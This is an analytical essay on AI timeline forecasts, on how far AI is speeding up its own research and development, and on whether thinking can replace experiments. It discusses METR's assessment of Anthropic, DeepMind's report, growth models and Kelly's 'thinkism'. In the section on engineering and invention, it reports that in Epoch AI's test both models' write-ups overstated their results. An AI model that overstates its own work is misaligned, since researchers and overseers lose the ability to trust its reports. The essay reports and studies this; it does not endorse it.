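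Superforecasters, who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments, have changed their minds much more. In a survey after a tournament in 2022, they gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The survey's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change in the world. In 2026 superforecasters gave AGI an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a median date of 2047. Together, the 2026 figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2047. The newer definition leaves out physical work, which must explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

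### What the expert panel expects

The 2026 figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

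For this round, AGI meant an AI system that anyone could buy and that met two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel's dates therefore concern only ability, the first step in the argument.

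The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that this happened, the median forecasts were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. These figures leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying them by 0.8 to include it gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts even odds in the later 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

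A critic could fairly cite this as a well-run survey that puts AGI about thirty years away. But the same experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, a "technology of the millennium" on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale. That includes an 11 per cent chance of an impact comparable to the rise of humans. Many of them evidently think AI could change the world a great deal before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

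### The shortest forecasts

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 is much more alarming. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

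The biggest influence on them was an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

Their dates come from extending trends, and a simple method from their August update shows how sensitive the results are. The method starts with the coding uplift *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If each doubling takes *d* months, the wait until an Automated Coder is:

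$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With these, the formula gives a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. But nobody has measured the present uplift well, and different estimates of it shift the date by more than two years. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April, which brings the date forward to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, based on a METR study whose result METR itself thought too low, and it moves the date to the spring of 2030.

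The group used several methods for its November update. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about research, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. These dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Some rely on what AI companies' staff say about their own work, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too optimistic, and the February date relies on METR's estimate.

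METR's estimate is loose, since METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Before the report appeared, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would already be speeding up progress by as much as they now infer. Either the forecast or the measurement may be bad, and they mostly blame the forecast. They also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main result.

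Most of the gap between this group and LEAP is a real disagreement. Both forecasts concern mental work, and the AI Futures Project sets the higher standard because its AI must beat top experts at virtually everything. LEAP closed its round in May, before most of the year's mathematical results, and asked when the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be some time after AGI arrived. Neither point explains a gap of more than twenty years.

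Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 per cent of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. Staff can see unreleased models, which makes their forecasts worth considering, but they also have money and reputations tied up in AI's success, which could bias them. Part of the second gap may come from differences in the work people do, since many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well, and most Americans don't.

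### How the forecasts did

Todd's comparison is the best available check on these forecasts, although he isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the hype. He now concludes that he was too cautious, and that superforecasters and the public were even more cautious. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done quite well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

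| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026, 97 per cent in 2030 | 40 per cent at the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | LEAP medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
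| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts were already higher than most people's. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers thought wild, was too low on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* described. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

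Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, so going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20. Someone who saw a gain of two points and expected two more over the next year would guess far too low.

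Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. The researchers' median was 2054, and Todd himself gave a 7 per cent chance by December 2027. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such rapid progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

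Some of these forecasts failed worse than others. A 60 per cent chance by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026, and an event given a 7 per cent chance does sometimes happen. The errors count against the forecasters because so many went in the same direction. But the five rows of the table are not independent tests, because the same burst of progress produced most of the results, and eighteen months is a short time. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to expect more may overestimate it.

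Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. Todd agreed with them, writing that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while". Revenue of $100 billion a year is enormous for two companies but only about a third of one per cent of US GDP. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would gain its current abilities, but were about right on how little it would change the economy so far. This weakens the objection that superintelligence is far off but does not affect the objection that it cannot act on the physical world.

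### From "far off" to "ignore for now"

Even if the critics are right that superintelligence is thirty or forty years away, they need another premise to conclude that nobody should work on the risk yet. The best-known statement of that conclusion comes from Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, who said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

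Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to do something about it. He also objected to the Mars comparison because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies are spending huge sums on building more capable AI. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

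The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path, while people disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming. But uncertainty about the date strengthens Russell's point about lead time. Suppose learning to control superintelligence takes 15 years, and LEAP's rough figures for AGI also apply to superintelligence. The second assumption makes superintelligence arrive sooner than the panel implied. Work that began in 2026 would finish in 2041, with about a 24 per cent chance of being too late. Starting in 2036 would raise that chance to about 41 per cent. The 15 years are invented, but any similar figure gives the same kind of result. Someone deciding when to start should look at the chance of an early arrival, which the median doesn't show.

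Ng's comparison also assumes that we would have plenty of warning. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, so people could start planning when the first cities looked crowded. The record in mathematics suggests that we may not get such warning with AI. Less than two years before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, the median researcher thought that was three decades away. Anyone waiting for most experts to agree that it was close would have started preparing too late.

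Preparing too early also has drawbacks, and this is the stronger part of Ng's argument. People who prepare for a machine that is still far off may prepare for the wrong kind. Before language models, safety researchers often imagined an AI with a goal that its programmers had written down, and some of that work applies poorly to systems that learn their behaviour in training. The researchers could have worked on harms that were already happening instead. False alarms also make the public less likely to believe the next warning. And if governments hold back a useful technology years before it becomes dangerous, people go without the medicines and other benefits it would have brought.

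Waiting still requires a guess about the future, however. AI Impacts points out that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on some forecast, even an unwritten one. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be very expensive if they are wrong about 2027, so a forecast of 2055 is a reasonable ground for opposing a pause in 2026. It is a poor reason to oppose research on how to control advanced AI. Paying a few thousand people to do that research would cost far less than a pause, and they can now test their ideas on real systems, which they couldn't do when Ng made his remark.

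## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that AI already helps to build its successors and will help more with each generation. Alan Turing and I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1950s and 1960s, but for decades nobody could test it. By the end of 2026, several groups had tried to measure the effect and got conflicting results.

### How the loop works

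AI companies improve their models by using more chips and by finding better software, such as a training method that reaches the same ability with less computing. To find better software, researchers think of an idea, write code to test it, run the test and decide what to try next. If an AI does some of this work, the same staff can test more ideas. The ideas that succeed go into the next model, which can do more of the work. Better software also lets the same chips run more copies of a model, so the company gains both more AI workers and more capable ones.

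The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that if models could do a mid-level engineer's work, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of engineers. Probably fewer than 10,000 people now do research on the most advanced AI, so one million would give each of them a hundred assistants. According to 80,000 Hours, the feedback loop of AI improving AI could run its course within months. Few people now find it plausible that this could happen overnight, as early writers wondered, because experiments and training runs take time.

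### When growth accelerates

AI research gets more workers as the software improves, but it also gets harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. A standard model from the economics of growth combines the two effects. Let *A* be the level of a company's software and *R* the research effort that goes into it. The software then improves at the percentage rate

$$g = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

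where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures returns to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 52 per cent faster. It doesn't make progress twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same machines. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the software level makes progress about 29 per cent slower for the same effort.

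When people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. When AI does it, research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal and slows down if β is greater. The table shows two invented cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

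| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in doubling time at each step | about 7 per cent shorter | about 11 per cent longer |
| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

At a steady pace the ten doublings would take five years, so the accelerating case doesn't look much like an explosion at first. But its doubling times keep shrinking, and an infinite number of them would fit into about seven and a half years. The formula must therefore fail before then, as the software approaches some limit on its efficiency. In the slowing case, the software still eventually reaches any given level if nothing else limits it.

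80,000 Hours states the condition as whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. In the model, software can double λ/β times before progress falls back to its old rate. This ratio is 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one. Estimates from past research leave both possibilities open, though 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that the true ratio is above one. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, modelled both the acceleration and the limits that would end it. In March 2025 he estimated that the most likely result was three years of progress in a single year, and that ten years of progress in a single year was possible. At recent rates of improvement, three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million on the same chips.

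### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the idea that AI can speed up its own development is that research requires experiments as well as ideas. An AI may propose a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but somebody has to train models to find out which work, and that takes chips and electricity. If researchers already spend most of their time waiting for results, faster thinking will mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to be run.

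How much this matters depends on how far research labour can replace computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

By this formula, a company that lost half of its R&D compute (the computing power that runs experiments) could keep up its pace with about 76 per cent more labour. To double its pace without more chips, it would need about 3.5 times as much labour. More labour can always make up for a lack of chips, but the amount needed keeps rising.

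A critic could reply that the formula assumes the objection is wrong. Suppose instead that progress equals 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*), where *L* is labour and *C* is R&D compute, all measured relative to today's levels. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast. Both formulas may fit a period in which labour and compute grew together, but they give very different results when only labour grows.

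People who work closely on the question disagree widely about how much AI progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about forty times. Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that researchers who worked forty times faster would much more than double the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about ten times. If the relationship is a simple power law, doubling the speed of research labour raises the pace of overall progress by about 14 per cent on Anthropic's figure and 23 per cent on Cotra's.

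Demand from AI data centres has already caused a shortage of memory chips, which hold the data that AI processors work on. Android Authority, in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), reports an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 per cent in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14 per cent that year and fall further in 2027. AI companies can still take a larger share of memory from makers of phones and computers, but not indefinitely. After that they will depend on new factories, which better training methods don't make open sooner.

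The best reply to the objection is that companies can get more out of the chips they have. If a new method trains a model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the software level would then double both the AI labour and what the R&D compute could do, so the two exponents would add up to 1. Software progress would accelerate if β was below 1, whereas with labour alone β would have to be below 0.55.

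This reply works only if small experiments are informative. Some training methods help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. These experiments grow as the newest models do, which offsets some of the savings. AI can also help by choosing better experiments, so that fewer fail. That depends on its judgement about research, which is harder to measure than the amount of code it writes.

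There is also a slower hardware loop, in which AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, which run more and better AI. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than for the software loop. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power three to four times a year and their revenue four to five times. From 1971 to 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. But those figures stop in 2011, and if Dettmers is right that chip performance per dollar peaked around 2018, the next 18-fold increase in investment will produce a much smaller gain.

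### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR, the independent organisation whose estimate shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

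Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. After October 2025 the index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa writes that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

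The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also fairly slow, which makes the change look larger. The unreleased models, however, strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged.

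Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that approach, and its effect may not repeat. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress, and thought other explanations more likely. For instance, Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was simply a larger model.

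METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee told the team that hiring was probably the biggest. METR judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

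If AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains the reasoning in four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
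2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally and R&D compute grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, at perhaps ten times.
4. Anthropic's staff say that their most capable internal model makes them about twelve times faster, which is close to that figure.

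The agreement between the last two figures is weak support. Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain, and the twelve comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In July, METR (2026) published a calculation based on the amount of code instead. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies code output by eight, a simple model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. This leaves out any help with other tasks, but it also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

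One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Labour was evidently the bottleneck in that case. But more experiments also require more computing, and Tadepalli criticises the 80 per cent figure on that basis. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but the chips that run experiments count as R&D compute. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more of it. If labour and R&D compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55 per cent of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Fifty-five per cent of METR's 80 per cent is about 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

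A defender of METR's figure could say that AI still deserves the credit because it made chips more useful, which led Anthropic to buy the extra ones. That is a fair explanation of the past year. The distinction between AI's contribution and that of the added chips matters more for predicting the next year, because if half of the acceleration came from adding chips, a shortage could end much of it.

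### How much of METR's evidence is public

Outsiders can check only a small part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which METR quotes, was that the details were confidential and could help competitors speed up. The public version includes METR's conclusions, its analysis of the AECI, the staff polls and some interview remarks, but omits the key intermediate measurements, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

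The redactions weaken some findings more than others. The public part of the analysis supports an acceleration on benchmarks of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. The claim that AI caused most of it depends on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted the reasons, as Cotra notes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the objection about chips, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

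There are reasons to trust METR anyway. It chose its own methods, and some of its conclusions were unwelcome to Anthropic. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just below two, and calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

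In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its computing. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which may provide more data. Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's visit, Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divides computing between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion.

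### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

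The lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* (2026), published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. In the growth model, effort has to keep rising to hold progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to DeepMind's research while the index rose no faster than before. Something may also have changed between October and the end of November. But the remark wasn't backed by a measurement, and the head of an AI company has reasons to describe its products as powerful. The October report is better evidence about the pace of progress, though it relies on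 an index that outsiders cannot inspect.

DeepMind's report and METR's could both be right about the companies they cover. Anthropic's staff may use AI more effectively, or Anthropic may have had more room to catch up. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation. Which company is typical matters for the wider forecast, but one company with a real lead could still start the loop of AI speeding up its own development.

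### Engineering and invention

The loop requires AI to do more than write code for other people's ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026, by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

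In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they gave AI agents two research questions with no published answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These tests cover only two research questions and one training method, which cannot represent a whole field, and they may already be out of date because the companies have since released better models. Their results are compatible with METR's estimate, which mostly concerns people who work faster with AI's help. But they count against Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will improve itself quickly because its progress is easy to test. The models in Epoch AI's test could measure how well each attempt worked and still found little. A proof checker can verify an argument with little computing, but each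 trial of a training method takes much more, so a model can't make up for poor ideas by trying millions of them.

If people still have to supply the ideas, research effort will not keep growing as the software improves, and the accelerating case in the model will not apply for long. Suppose choosing what to try next takes a tenth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly. The work then goes ten times faster and stays at that speed until AI can also choose what to try.

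## Whether thinking can replace experiments

A company can speed up AI experiments by buying more chips, but experiments on cells, patients and fusion reactors are harder to speed up, because cells divide and diseases progress at their own pace. This fact is the starting point for one of the best-known arguments that a superintelligence would change the physical world slowly.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

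In his late 2008 essay *Thinkism*, Kelly defines thinkism as the belief that a clever enough mind could solve any problem just by thinking about it. He accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, perhaps well before 2045, but he rejects a story then popular among believers in the Singularity, a future period of technical progress too fast for anyone to foresee its results. In that story, a new superintelligence takes only hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later has proteins that assemble themselves into nanotechnology. Kelly predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such a machine appears.

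He argues that knowledge about the world has to come from observing and testing it. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading every published paper, because the answer isn't in them. Without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Scientists could simulate a cell on a computer, but they would have to check the simulation against real cells, and that checking can't be rushed. A superintelligence will have "thoughts but not results" until it runs experiments and builds prototypes that fail.

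Kelly is right about the two-day story, but his examples don't support his conclusion that his readers needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. He grants that AI could speed up discovery significantly but never says by how much. If a century of medical research took thirty years instead, many people now alive would see the results.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, gives the gain when only part of a job gets faster. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that AI can accelerate, and *s* the factor by which AI accelerates it. Then:

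$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes ten years, of which 40 per cent is spent thinking and the rest waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years. If AI thinks infinitely fast, the six years of waiting remain, so the project speeds up by a factor of only 1.67. Increasing the speed of thought beyond tenfold therefore saves less than five months.

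The formula is a useful check on claims of large speedups. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic found that one of its models sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. If those parts take one year of a ten-year programme, the drug arrives about eleven months sooner. Anthropic itself writes in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that many obstacles to faster drug development are matters of policy and operations.

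But the six-year minimum holds only if the experiments stay the same. Suppose the six years consist of twelve rounds of six months each, and researchers need the results of one round to plan the next. A project with *H* years of thinking and *n* rounds of length *t* takes

$$T = \frac{H}{s} + n\,t$$

years. Better thinking can reduce *n*, by choosing experiments that reveal more, and sometimes *t*, by finding quicker ones.

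| What changes | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 12 rounds of 6 months | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 12 rounds of 6 months | 6.4 years | 1.6 |
| Thinking is instant | none | 12 rounds of 6 months | 6 years | 1.7 |
| Thinking is instant and the project needs fewer rounds | none | 4 rounds of 6 months | 2 years | 5 |
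| Each round is also shorter | none | 4 rounds of 3 months | 1 year | 10 |

Most of the possible gain comes from the last two rows. Kelly's argument shows that the total can't fall to zero, but not whether it is six years or one. These figures are invented, and the dispute is about how far *n* and *t* can fall in a given science.

### Learning more from each experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, proposes that an AI could run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many in parallel and start with the most useful ones. Its example of parallel work is an automated drug-screening machine that performs 1,536 tiny chemical tests at once. It also suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

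Better experimental design could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of a million hypotheses is true. Someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 experiments on average. Someone who can design each experiment to eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses needs only 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. All 20 could run at once if the researcher numbers the hypotheses in binary and designs each experiment to settle one digit. But no intelligence could guarantee finding the answer with fewer than 20 yes-or-no results. Real research is also harder than this example, because results are noisy, the true hypothesis may not be on the list, and often nobody can build an experiment that splits the list in half.

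Anthropic's work on protein design shows how choosing better candidates can reduce the number of experiments needed. Claude designed binders, small proteins meant to latch onto a target protein, as many drugs do. Working in sessions of one or two days, with specialist design programs and almost no human help, it produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested the designs and found 354 that bound, with at least one for each of 14 targets. The success rate was between 22.6 and 35.1 per cent, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. On average, a laboratory has to test eight designs to find one that works at a success rate of 12.5 per cent, but only about three at 35 per cent.

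The comparison is rough, because the typical rate comes from other people's campaigns and most of Claude's targets were well-studied benchmarks. For one target, the laboratories couldn't confirm that any of Claude's 90 designs worked. Testing still took weeks. If an expert needs four weeks to design a binder and a laboratory needs four weeks to test it, cutting the design work to two days reduces the total from eight weeks to a little over four. A binder is also only the first step towards a drug.

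Simulation can replace an experiment when scientists already know the rules and have enough computing power. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its success makes the protein-folding part of the story Kelly mocked look much less absurd. However, AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over decades. *Think Twice* accepts that physical tests have to verify a simulation, but points out that researchers can then reuse the verified parts at computer speed, as engineers do when they design a bridge. Simulation works badly for chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten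 days.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests judging how much intelligence would help in each field by asking what the marginal returns to intelligence are and what runs short once it is plentiful. In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of something, with everything else fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot.

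Amodei lists five limits. Some experiments take a fixed time and must be done in sequence, and sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow the use of technologies even when they work, and no one can get around the laws of physics. He therefore accepts most of Kelly's premises, including the one about particle physics, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Unlike Kelly, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

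Amodei predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thought can't achieve that unless thinking takes up at least 90 per cent of research time. That seems very unlikely in biology, where experiments on animals take months and trials on people take years. His forecast therefore depends on changing the experiments, and he gives an argument for expecting this. He estimates that perhaps more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. The same people often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets and years after the discovery became possible. He concludes that a shortage of talent holds back such discoveries more than slow experiments do. He also thinks many of them are independent, so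 AI could pursue many at once.

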